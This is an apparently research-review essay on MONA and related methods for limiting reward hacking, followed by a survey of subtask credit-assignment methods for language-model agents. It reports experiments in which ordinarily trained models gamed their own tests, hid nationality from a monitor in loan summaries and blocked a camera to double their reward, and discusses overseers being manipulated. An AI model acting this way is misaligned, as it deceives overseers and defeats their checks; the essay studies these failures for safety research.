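How strongly the incentive to tamper returns depends on when the labelling happens. A grader trained once and then frozen can reward only tampering that appeared in its training data or looks similar. If the developer keeps labelling the policy's latest attempts, each new trick that works gets good labels as soon as the policy finds it. But Wang and colleagues' experience shows why developers would want to keep updating the grader, and Setlur and colleagues expect larger gains from updating the prover during training.

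Requiring roll-outs and a judge to agree helps a little. They would disagree about the edited test file, so Zhang and colleagues' filter would discard the example, and the grader would learn neither to approve of tampering nor to reject it. VeriGate's gate guards against a faulty grader, but in this example the program that checks the answer is faulty. The gate offers no protection because it relies on that program whenever some attempts pass and others fail.

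Roll-outs also can't help with tasks whose results arrive too late to train on. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known answer for every question and would have to change for open-ended tasks. For such tasks, people or models have to judge the steps themselves. The model that judged the 860,000 solutions for Zhang and colleagues scores 61.2 on ProcessBench. On the hardest of the benchmark's four problem sets, it finds the first mistake in only 37% of flawed solutions.

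## Experiments that limit how far ahead training looks

A coding agent can get a good label by editing its own test file if the label comes from running the tests. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to remove the incentive for such tricks, even when nobody can recognise them. MONA combines a one-step horizon with an overseer's approval.

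In the main MONA experiments, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used exactly the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. DeepMind's 2022 comparison on school problems changed both the horizon and the source of the labels, so it could not separate their effects.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea goes back to the approval-directed agents that Christiano proposed in 2014, which take the action they expect an overseer to rate highest. A chess program of this kind would play the moves its overseer considers good, which are not always the winning moves. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected milder mistakes. An approval-directed agent with a careless overseer would act carelessly, but an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem.

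An agent that learns from ratings could still tamper with them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL* (2020) describes how ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this even when training looks only one step ahead. Suppose a robot can either tidy a room or hack the overseer's terminal so that it shows a rating of 10 for any action. The overseer would rate tidying 7 and hacking 0. If the robot hacks the terminal and then reads its rating for doing so, it sees 10 and learns to hack.

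The paper's remedy is decoupled approval, which makes the action being trained independent of any corruption in the feedback. For example, the overseer can rate an action chosen separately from the one the robot carries out. If the robot hacks the terminal half the time, the false 10s fall evenly on both actions. Tidying then averages 8.5 and hacking 5, so the robot learns to tidy.

Lindner, a MONA researcher, told AI safety podcast host Filan that the project began as a study of process supervision. Some people had used that term for exactly what MONA does, but its meaning later broadened to any feedback on steps, even if training still adds up that feedback over the whole attempt.

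### The two objectives

Instead of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, the sum that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises, MONA chooses the present step to maximise

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is the overseer's approval. All the foresight has to come from the overseer. If the approval matched the best policy's values exactly, MONA would find the best policy, just as an exact exit bonus sends Dietterich's robot to the right door.

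Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, a system gets a high total reward from an undesired strategy of two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. They consider the multi-step kind more dangerous because it gives a system more options, can lead to situations no person has seen before, and lets early steps undermine how later ones are judged.

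Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper compares the two methods by their control incentives. A system has a control incentive over something if it could do better on its training objective by controlling that thing directly. When an ordinary learner chooses an action, it has this incentive over all the situations and rewards that follow. A MONA learner has it only over the action's immediate result, the reward for the action, and the overseer's approval. The proof uses a diagram of what influences what to find paths from the action to anything included in the objective. In MONA's diagram, no such path goes through a later step.

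The overseer's approval is still on that list, so the theorem does not rule out misleading the overseer within a step. The theorem also assumes that the diagram is correct. If approval depends on what happens later, there is again a path through later steps.

### Writing tests and then code

The first experiment models a developer who cannot check programs reliably and depends on the AI for help. Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes a program. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but is not told to check whether they cover the problem. The program's reward is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character.

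That penalty is large. A 500-character program loses a full point, as much as it can gain by passing every test. The model therefore benefits from tests that a very short program can pass. Here is a comparison with made-up numbers:

| | Thorough tests and a real solution | One easy test repeated ten times and a constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.6 | 0.9 |
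| Total that ordinary training counts when it adjusts the test-writing | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total that MONA counts | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using 649 problems and keeping 500 others for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. When one problem asked for a program to sort a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than the MONA models but did worse on tests they had not written. The MONA models improved throughout training, and on the same problem MONA produced a program that sorted the list.

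In the table, MONA gives both strategies the same reward, so it is not obvious why the model kept writing good tests. When Filan asked about this, Lindner said that the model tended to write reasonable tests to begin with, and nothing in MONA's training pushed it away from them. He also suspected that the grader gave some extra credit for thorough tests, despite its instructions. The team had not tried a grader that rewarded correctness alone.

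MONA's success may therefore have depended partly on an overseer that was better than the design intended. Lindner considers this realistic because a person would also find ten copies of one test odd. Ordinary training still produced the trick with the same overseer, so shortening the horizon did make a difference.

The starting point was also artificial, because the researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They did this because Google had already trained the model heavily on programming, which left little room for improvement. Without this prompt, ordinary training usually still led to cheating, but the model learned nothing new with MONA. Much of the improvement with MONA may therefore have come from recovering skills that the prompt had suppressed.

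Some models found a trick that fits inside one step. They wrote a program that recognised each test's input and returned the expected answer. The length penalty, not MONA, discouraged this.

### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same model handles invented loan applications. It first summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant after reading only the summary. A fixed copy of the model acts as a monitor and penalises summaries that refer to nationality, even indirectly.

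The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

In five runs with each method, ordinary training took the model well above this limit, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the model was using nationality by changing only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, so its summaries must have carried the information in a form that the monitor missed. MONA's score was close to 0.4 and hardly changed in the same test.

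They conclude that developers who use a monitor's verdict as a reward should not train over the full horizon unless they can tolerate a model that conceals its reasoning. They compare a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.

However, the experiment does not show that the monitor caused the concealment. When the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, the results were much the same. They think the model rarely mentioned nationality even before training. The incentive to pass on the information came from the reward for the decision, which MONA leaves out when training the summary.

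MONA still trains the second step to use whatever the summary contains. Filan suggested that a summary might accidentally carry traces of nationality, and Lindner thought that stronger training might teach the model to use those traces. If so, the result might be less clean with a more capable model.

In both experiments, the reward for the last step comes from a result that is available immediately, either the tests the program passes or the known correct decision on a loan. The experiments support the argument that process supervision can reduce gaming, but they provide little evidence about whether the method can train systems for tasks such as long-range policy.

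Another experiment with language models was inconclusive. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent.

### A camera, two boxes and longer horizons

The coding and loan tasks had only two steps each. To study longer ones, Farquhar and colleagues used a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. They want the agent to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 per move, and it has at most 50 moves. Pushing in one box earns a little under 1 point. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both into the hole and earn almost twice as much.

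The researchers computed a policy using the reward they actually wanted, which subtracts a point for every box after the first, and used that policy to provide the approval. With this approval and a one-step horizon, the agent learned to push in one box. The overseer effectively knew the right move in every situation, and a real overseer would know much less.

They also used the grid to test horizons between one step and the whole task. With an M-step horizon, training counts the rewards for the next M steps, and later outcomes can affect it only through approval. Discounting shrinks later rewards but never removes them completely. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its value, so a large enough reward could make a distant hack worthwhile.

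As the horizon grew, agents became more likely to block the camera. When the researchers changed the boxes so that it took two or three to block the view, the horizon could be longer before agents blocked it. A developer who does not know what hacks are possible cannot work out a safe horizon in advance, so the researchers recommend a conservative estimate.

An agent that looks further ahead does not always earn more. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks best over two steps turns out badly later. A short horizon also may not prevent every long hack. An agent could take the first steps of one because they happen to look good, and then be close enough to the reward to finish it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training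 that searches for such plans.

The researchers added random errors to the approval to imitate a worse overseer, and agents then needed a longer horizon to learn the task. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for good performance and short enough to avoid hacking. Agents with no approval also needed a longer horizon, but they hacked less than agents with very inaccurate approval. Real overseers' mistakes are probably less random. An overseer who overrates confident-sounding plans, for example, would reward the same flaw repeatedly.

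They also repeated the comparison with a neural network and a standard training algorithm. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to blocking the camera and MONA led to the intended behaviour. In another test, they started with a network that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA made it stop. So MONA can both keep an agent from discovering the hack and remove the hack after the agent has learned it.

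### How the overseer decides what to approve

MONA's protection depends on approving each step without using its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by replacing the monitor's judgement with roll-outs. A frozen model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval.

The hacking returned even though the optimisation horizon was still one step. The model learned to write summaries that did not state nationality but still led the frozen model to use it. Roll-out labels for mathematics have the same weakness.

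The researchers describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | The overseer must be able to finish the plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the AI continues | The AI can make a step look better than it is |
| A stronger predictor does this, such as a prediction market or a research team | It may foresee a high reward without reporting that the reward comes from a hack |
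| The overseer finishes the task, in reality or in a simulator, and uses the result | The AI's step may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The AI finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator get approval |
| The AI finishes the task in reality, and the overseer repeats the usual calculation of rewards | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

They used the second method in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. It is less restrictive than the first, because people can often recognise a good plan they could not have carried out. The roll-out experiment resembles the fourth method but uses a frozen model instead of an overseer.

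The overseer can consider some consequences of an action. In comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post about MONA, one of the researchers suggested showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate result of each action. He thought this was mostly safe, and it would catch simple mistakes, such as a click on the wrong link.

A designer also has to choose the size of a step. Lindner told Filan that each step should be as large as possible without giving the model room to cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people cannot undo. For example, a research agent might work for an hour before someone judges its approach, instead of working for a day and getting a reward for the final result. Larger steps give the model more freedom to find good strategies, but they are harder to judge and leave more room for single-step hacks.

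### A partial reproduction

In the camera experiment, the researchers calculated the approval from the correct reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried learning the approval from examples instead. He trained one classifier to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, then used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

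| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with learned approval (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and hacked | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from data that the original team released with its code. Heath confirmed the contrast in those data and reran a simpler version of the experiment that uses no neural network. He did not repeat the million-step training, so the table is not independent evidence that MONA prevents hacking.

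The third column is new but hard to interpret. The agent had less than a five-hundredth of the original training and usually failed at the task. As Heath points out, an agent that can do very little has no opportunity to hack. With more training, it might have learned the intended behaviour or started to block the camera. Most of his settings also had only one run, with between 768 and 3,072 training steps. His learned overseer could not train a useful agent in so few steps, and the experiment does not establish whether the overseer would stay safe with a capable agent.

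### Hacking the overseer's forecast

Richard Ngo, who also worked on decoupled approval, criticised this approach in his 2020 post *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. In an example Filan takes from the post, an AI is writing a book, and an overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. She expects it to sell well but does not notice that it would be propaganda for AI. She approves the paragraph, so training rewards the first step of a plan that she would reject if she understood it. The horizon is only one step long, but the reward still depends on the long-term payoff because she based her approval on a forecast of it.

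Lindner accepts that such a plan could get more approval than any other. He doubts that training would find it, because training changes a model gradually, and the early steps of a hack usually look strange. A person who does not recognise the hack will still tend to prefer a step that makes sense. In ordinary training, a large later reward can outweigh that small preference, but MONA does not count the later reward.

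Filan answered with a hypothetical example in which each small change is rewarded. An AI that designs chemicals happens to produce one that is slightly toxic and puts people in a good mood. The overseer predicts she will like the result, so she approves it now. Training then favours chemicals that affect her judgement a little more each time. Lindner did not object to the logic of the example and described it as a case where the outcome leaks into the approval.

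The danger is an overseer who can predict that a step will pay off without understanding how. An overseer who doesn't foresee the payoff gives the step no extra approval, and one who understands how the payoff comes about will object. Lindner thinks the dangerous case is rare and found it hard to come up with realistic examples.

Delegation seems to be a fairly ordinary case in which an overseer can predict a plan's result but not its methods. If an AI proposes to set up a company with a profit target, the overseer may correctly expect the company to meet the target without knowing how. Filan raised this kind of example, and Lindner said his team had no general way to design approval that avoids the problem. The overseer could refuse to approve any plan whose methods she cannot follow, but that would rule out much useful work.

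### Can an overseer recognise a useful step?

Byrnes objected in 2023 that a supervisor may be unable to pick out the useful step from a huge number of sensible ones. This objection applies to MONA too. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post, one of the researchers agreed that Byrnes had described the same idea.

The researchers did not answer this argument directly, but they did respond to a commenter who worried that an agent would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. They gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, she can see the mistake at the next step and approve going back. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

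This works because most people know how to book a table. The supervisor of Byrnes's aeroplane project does not know what the project needs, so she may not notice that it has gone wrong.

Lindner's remarks to Filan are a better reply. He finds research proposals much easier to judge than to write, and often tells students that an idea is excellent when he would not have thought of it himself. An AI could therefore search for ideas that its overseer can recognise as good but not produce. The overseer could also consult other experts or spend far longer judging a proposal than the AI spends on it. This makes it plausible that MONA could produce a system more capable than its overseer, but it does not show that the overseer could reliably pick the best of a thousand plausible proposals, which Byrnes thinks would be necessary.

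One commenter proposed a more direct test, letting the overseer model choose the actions itself and comparing its performance with that of the model it trained. One of the researchers replied that performance rose during training in both language-model experiments, but he acknowledged that some of the feedback came from running code and from known loan decisions. In the coding task, the prompt had also made the model worse than its overseer at the start. So we can't tell from these experiments how much a model can gain from an overseer's judgement alone.

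### Strategies that no overseer foresees

MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies if its overseer does not see their value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

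Any strategy that wins at Go is a good one, because winning is the goal. When the reward measures the goal imperfectly, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward. Using MONA means losing the brilliant strategies to avoid the exploits.

Filan, who has followed computer Go closely, thinks move 37 is a poor example. Lee did not dismiss it, and commentators came to see some sense in it, so a top player of the time might have approved of it. Some opening moves that later programs discovered are better examples, because they looked wrong to people who had not yet played out about ten more moves.

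He suggested training a Go program on approval based on a strong amateur's judgement, to measure how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and thought that approval from good enough players might take a program well beyond human level. In theory, the program is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the player whose judgement it uses, and only if the approval correctly predicts how that player would do from each position. An experiment like this would measure how much performance is lost with a short horizon much better than a two-step coding task would, because Go has a reliable final result and a game lasts around 200 moves.

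### Goals from elsewhere, and more realistic tests

A model trained with MONA might still plan over many steps towards goals that it acquired in other training or developed in a way its designers did not intend. For example, it might choose an action now because the action commits later copies of the model to the same goal. Farquhar and colleagues consider this concern reasonable and attribute it largely to discussions such as Ngo's.

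The researchers who proposed MONA did not recommend it in 2025 for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward, and that a short horizon might reduce performance too much. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures were unacceptable and nobody trusted the monitor to catch them all. They expected the method to become more useful as systems learned strategies that people could not check.

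Lindner told Filan that the team had started with more complex coding and multi-agent tasks, hoping to demonstrate MONA in realistic settings. At the time, language models explored too poorly for multi-step reinforcement learning to work, with or without MONA. He expected such tests to be much easier with newer models, and wanted researchers to build the best agent they could for a real task and then compare different kinds of approval. He was also interested in reasoning models, whose developers often reward only the final answer. Rewarding a chain of thought for looking good might hide a problem instead of removing it, as in the loan experiment.

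## Agents trained on subtasks against agents trained on the whole task

The MONA paper accepts that a short horizon might reduce performance. *The spectrum* (Ought, 2022) concedes more broadly that developers can almost always improve a system on any one metric by training all of it together. The separately built parts are one of the settings that end-to-end training can choose from, so the best available setting scores at least as well as they do. Training doesn't always find the best setting, as the parity puzzle showed, but it often finds one that beats the separately built parts when there are plenty of results to learn from.

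Machine translation is a well-known case. Until the mid-2010s, the leading systems combined separately built parts, including a table of phrase translations, a model of word order and a model of fluent text. Developers used overall translation quality only to tune how much weight each part got. Single neural networks trained on pairs of sentences then overtook these systems, and Google began moving its translation service to one in 2016. Ought acknowledges that the same thing happened across computer vision and language processing, and wrote in 2022 that it didn't know how to make the older designs competitive.

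Translation suits end-to-end training because people have translated enormous numbers of sentences, and each translation gives the system a result to aim for. An agent that runs a simulated experiment has much less to learn from. It may act for 30 turns and then get a single score, which makes credit assignment hard, because the score doesn't show which actions helped. In 2026, several teams tried to solve this problem by crediting each subtask separately. They mainly wanted higher scores, so many of their methods credit a subtask for its contribution to the final result rather than for how well the agent did the subtask itself.

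### Dividing one reward among subtasks

*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at a science task that both score 0.4. In the first, the agent doesn't gather everything it needs, while in the second it gathers the right objects but misinterprets what happens. GRPO gives every part of an attempt equal credit, so if 0.4 is below average, it discourages the good gathering in the second attempt along with the bad interpretation.

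Their method, RLDS, starts from a fixed list of subtasks for each kind of task and then works like this:

1. The model attempts the task several times, and the environment scores each attempt.
2. The same model grades every subtask in each attempt from 1 to 5, and names the turn that decided how that subtask went.
3. A program divides the attempt's reward among the subtasks in proportion to each grade minus 1.
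4. It compares each subtask's share with the average share for that subtask across the group.
5. It concentrates the resulting credit around the turn that the model named.

Here are the two attempts with made-up grades, assuming that they are the whole group:

| | Gathered too little | Misinterpreted the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Grades for gathering and interpreting | 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 |
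| Shares of the reward | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.1 |
| Credit with RLDS | −0.1 and +0.1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Credit with GRPO | 0 | 0 |

GRPO learns nothing from this pair. RLDS encourages the good gathering in one attempt and the good interpretation in the other.

Terzolo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Turns allowed | Gain over GRPO | Time per training step |
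|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 30 | 11.5 points | 11% less |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 10 | 9.8 points | 139% more |
| DeepResearch (research reports) | 10 | No clear gain | 64% more |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several sources) | 5 | No clear gain | 126% more |

The proposed explanation for the differences is how much results varied between subtasks within an attempt. On ScienceWorld, an agent often did well on one subtask and badly on another, and the turns that decided those results were far apart. On the two benchmarks without a clear gain, the subtasks tended to go well or badly together, so a single score for the attempt already contained most of the information.

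Splitting the reward may not account for the whole improvement. Unlike ordinary GRPO, RLDS also has the model write down what went wrong in its worst attempts, try again from the turn where the trouble started, and learn from successful retries. Terzolo and colleagues also compared the methods after equal numbers of training steps, although a step on FrozenLake took more than twice as long with RLDS. Singh and colleagues' results on mathematics show that such a lead can disappear when both methods get the same amount of time.

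Each subtask gets a grade, but the grades only determine how to divide a reward that depends on the result. If an attempt scores zero, every share is zero, and even a subtask that the agent did perfectly can't earn positive credit. If an agent gets a high score by cheating, the grades only determine which subtask gets the credit. Terzolo and colleagues chose this rule because the model grades its own work and could otherwise raise its reward by grading generously.

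The model's judgement still has some influence over which attempts training favours, because the subtasks have different weights. On FrozenLake, planning a route has a weight of 0.35 and staying inside the grid 0.10, so moving part of the reward from the lighter subtask to the heavier one increases the credit for the whole attempt. People set the subtasks and their weights by hand, and Terzolo and colleagues needed several tries to find a good list of subtasks for each benchmark.

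### Subgoals that the agent sets itself

An agent can also choose its own subtasks. In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes three things on every turn: whether to keep or replace its current subgoal, the subgoal itself, and its next action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the agent might keep the subgoal "find a cup" for several turns, then switch to "clean the cup".

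Each of the three gets its own credit. A second network, the critic, learns from results to estimate how well the task will go from a given situation. Suppose the critic estimates a 60% chance of success if the agent keeps its subgoal and 80% if it sets a new one, and the agent currently switches 30% of the time. Switching then gets a credit of 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.14, and keeping gets −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06.

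HiPER stops assigning credit for actions at the end of the current subgoal, but the credit for the last action includes the critic's estimate of the value of the state where the next subgoal begins. This has the same effect as the exit bonus in Dietterich's two-door example, except that HiPER learns the bonus from results.

HiPER is therefore still end-to-end optimisation. Peng and colleagues prove that, with an exact critic and suitable settings, the average update is the one that improves the reward for the whole task. Nobody judges whether "clean the cup" is a sensible subgoal or checks that the agent cleaned it.

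They tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | ALFWorld | ALFWorld tasks with two objects | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only (GRPO) | 85.4% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Final result with a critic (PPO) | 82.8% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
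| Credit for each action, no subgoals (GiGPO) | 90.8% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 97.4% | 95.5% | 83.3% |

The gain is large on tasks that require finding and placing two objects one after the other, where separate subgoals should help. HiPER also reached 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, compared with about 140 for PPO and GRPO.

Peng and colleagues report that the agent switched subgoals often early in training and later learned to keep each one for several turns. When Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues trained much smaller models with the same code (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, 2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter agent was still switching often at the end of training. On more than half of all turns, it replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn, which is too short for a subgoal to coordinate a series of actions.

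The proposed remedy, STAC, subtracts 0.1 from the credit for a decision to keep or replace a subgoal if the agent replaces the subgoal after one turn or keeps one that has already lasted eight turns. It leaves the task reward and all other credit unchanged.

| Results with the 0.6-billion-parameter model | GiGPO | HiPER | HiPER with STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on ALFWorld | 59.1% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
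| Success on WebShop | 51.3% | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Turns with an early replacement, ALFWorld | – | 55% | 7% |
| Turns with an early replacement, WebShop | – | 60% | 15% |

The size of STAC's gain is very uncertain because each method was run only three times. On ALFWorld, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.2 to 16 points. STAC also gained 3.9 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and more than that on a model from another family, which makes it more likely that the effect is real.

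HiPER beat GiGPO by 24 points on ALFWorld even though its subgoals kept changing, so much of its lead at this size may come from something other than lasting subgoals.

STAC's penalty gives the agent feedback on how it works, regardless of the result. But the rule counts only turns, so an agent could satisfy it by writing a meaningless subgoal and keeping it for four turns. When Hamidi and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.1 to 0.4, the agent broke the rule even less often, but its success rate on ALFWorld tasks fell to 87.5%.

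### Training a planner and an actor together

HiPER uses one model for both planning and acting. *JHiMA-WebRL* (Mondal and Wang, 2026) instead trains two 7-billion-parameter models to carry out tasks on websites. The planner reads the request and the first screenshot, then writes a list of subtasks. The actor uses the list to decide what to click or type. Before reinforcement learning, both models learned from about 76,000 example plans that a stronger model had prepared from recordings of people and agents doing tasks.

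For each training task, the planner writes three plans and the actor tries each one seven times. Suppose the actor succeeds five times with one plan and twice with each of the others. The average success rate is 43%, so the first plan gets a credit of +0.29 and the others get −0.14 each. The actor's attempts are compared only with other attempts using the same plan. A success with the good plan gets +0.29, while a success with a poor plan gets +0.71, because the actor had less help from the plan.

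This distinguishes the two models without feedback on individual subtasks. The planner learns to write whatever plans lead the actor to succeed, so its subtasks get credit only for their contribution to the result. Every part of a plan also gets the same credit, and the planner can't revise its plan once the actor has started.

Mondal and Wang measured success on 154 tasks, averaged over four evaluations:

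| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Planner and actor, trained together | 37.2% |
| Actor alone, no plans, 7 attempts per training task | 35.2% |
| Actor alone, no plans, 21 attempts per training task | 34.9% |
| Planner and actor, no reinforcement learning | 35.1% |
| Planner and actor, only the actor trained by reinforcement learning | 33.4% |
| ScaleCUA, a single 32-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning | 24.0% |

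The paper emphasises the 13-point lead over ScaleCUA, but the actor led by almost as much without any plans, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as the base model or its earlier training. ScaleCUA also scored 44.2% in its developers' own evaluation, before this extra training, which shows how much the scores depend on the set-up.

The fairer comparison is with the actor alone, where planning adds about two points, or roughly three tasks out of 154. Mondal and Wang acknowledge that variation between runs could affect differences of this size. So this experiment gives little evidence that splitting the task beats training one agent on all of it.

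### Freezing the subagents

Joint training becomes harder as the number of agents grows. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term "agent swarm" for a system in which one model, the orchestrator, creates subagents while it works, gives each a subtask, and combines their results. The subagents can work at the same time and use different tools or models.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, trained the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5 while keeping the subagents frozen. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6. The survey found no other public industrial system whose developer explicitly says it trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Moonshot has not published enough detail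 for others to reproduce the training.

Freezing the subagents makes credit assignment easier because their replies become part of the orchestrator's environment, like the results of a web search. If training adjusted all 100 subagents using one final score, it would penalize a subagent that did its job perfectly when the plan was bad. The orchestrator would also have trouble learning which plans work, because the same plan might fail at one point in training and succeed at another as the subagents changed. With frozen subagents, a lasting change in the success rate has to come from the orchestrator.

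Mondal and Wang separate the two kinds of credit by repeating each plan seven times, which takes 21 complete attempts per task. This would take a lot of compute if every attempt involved dozens of subagents. Freezing the subagents avoids these repeated attempts, but then they can't learn to do their subtasks better, and the orchestrator has to work around their weaknesses. Freezing the planner can also go wrong. In Mondal and Wang's experiment, training the actor with a frozen planner gave a slightly lower score than no reinforcement learning at all.

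Freezing the subagents doesn't remove the incentive to game the result, because an orchestrator trained on the final score still learns to give whatever instructions raise that score. Similarly, the summary writer in MONA's loan experiment learned to influence a frozen decision-maker. An orchestrator may also create subagents that do no useful work. To discourage this, Moonshot uses a measure called critical steps, which, according to the survey, distinguishes parallel progress from padding.

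### Rewarding a subtask for its own result

Some work on robots comes closer to judging subtasks on their own merits. In *StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a language model divides each instruction into subtasks before training starts and keeps only those that represent progress and that a program can check from the state of the simulator. For packing a lunch, it keeps "open the box" but drops "approach the box", which has no clear finishing point, and "open the gripper", which can also happen during a failed attempt.

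The robot gets a reward the first time it completes a subtask, provided it has already done the ones that must come before. It can add the chicken and the apple in either order, but closing an empty box earns nothing. The reward is

0.6 / (1 + T/D),

where T is how long the robot has taken since its last rewarded subtask and D is the average time in human demonstrations. A robot that matches the demonstrations gets 0.3, and one that takes twice as long gets 0.2. Completing the whole task earns another 2.0.

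Yin and colleagues compared this with methods that reward only the complete task, giving all of them the same amount of practice. These are the success rates for two robot-control models:

| | Kitchen tasks, GR00T-N1.5 | Kitchen tasks, π0.5 | Tabletop tasks, GR00T-N1.5 | Tabletop tasks, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 39.3% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Best method without subtask rewards | 41.5% | 41.9% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
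| StructRL | 49.1% | 45.8% | 96.6% | 96.2% |

Removing parts of the method in turn showed that the rewards for completed subtasks accounted for most of the gain, while the rules about order and speed added smaller improvements. With GR00T-N1.5, the advantage on kitchen tasks grew from 2.7 points on the shortest to 7.0 on the longest. This is good evidence that separate feedback on subtasks helps with longer tasks, at least when a program can check the subtasks reliably.

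In StructRL, the robot earns the reward for a subtask whether or not it finishes packing the lunch. But the program checks only the subtask's result, not how the robot achieved it. Training also adds up later rewards, including the one for the whole task, so an early action still gets credit for making a later check easier to pass. StructRL therefore gives feedback without waiting for the final result, but it lacks the short horizon that Ought's argument against gaming also requires.

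Subtask feedback can also leave the original goal unchanged. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a program that measures a robot's progress through its subtasks. The method uses this measure as a potential, so the best policy stays the same. On some difficult tasks, it succeeded almost every time, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. The subtasks made the goal much easier to learn, but the agent would still benefit from exploiting any flaw in the final reward.

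### Whether subtasks keep their meaning

Ought warned that end-to-end training gradually changes what the parts of a system do, until nobody can interpret them separately. For instance, a planner and an actor trained together could come to use "check the order page" as a signal for some other action that happens to work, which would mislead a supervisor who read the plan.

Mondal and Wang had another model judge which subtasks the actor completed in each attempt. If one successful and one failed attempt are picked at random, the successful one has the larger share of completed subtasks about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was almost identical before and after reinforcement learning (83.6% and 83.8%), so joint training didn't weaken the link between completing the plan and completing the task.

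This is mildly reassuring, but the training was short, only one pass through 647 tasks. Completed subtasks could also predict success even if a supervisor would not approve of them as steps. A more direct test would give the trained planner's subtasks to an actor that had never trained with it. If the subtasks helped this actor just as much, they would probably still mean what they appear to mean.

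Success rates can't reveal reward hacking either. On all these benchmarks, a program or a language model can check the result soon after the agent finishes, and an agent that learned to fool the checker would appear more successful. To detect this, researchers would need a second measure that training never uses, like the independent tests in MONA's coding experiment. They would also need to include an agent trained with MONA, with each subtask as one step. Its score on a benchmark such as ALFWorld would show how much performance is lost on a long task by training with a short horizon.

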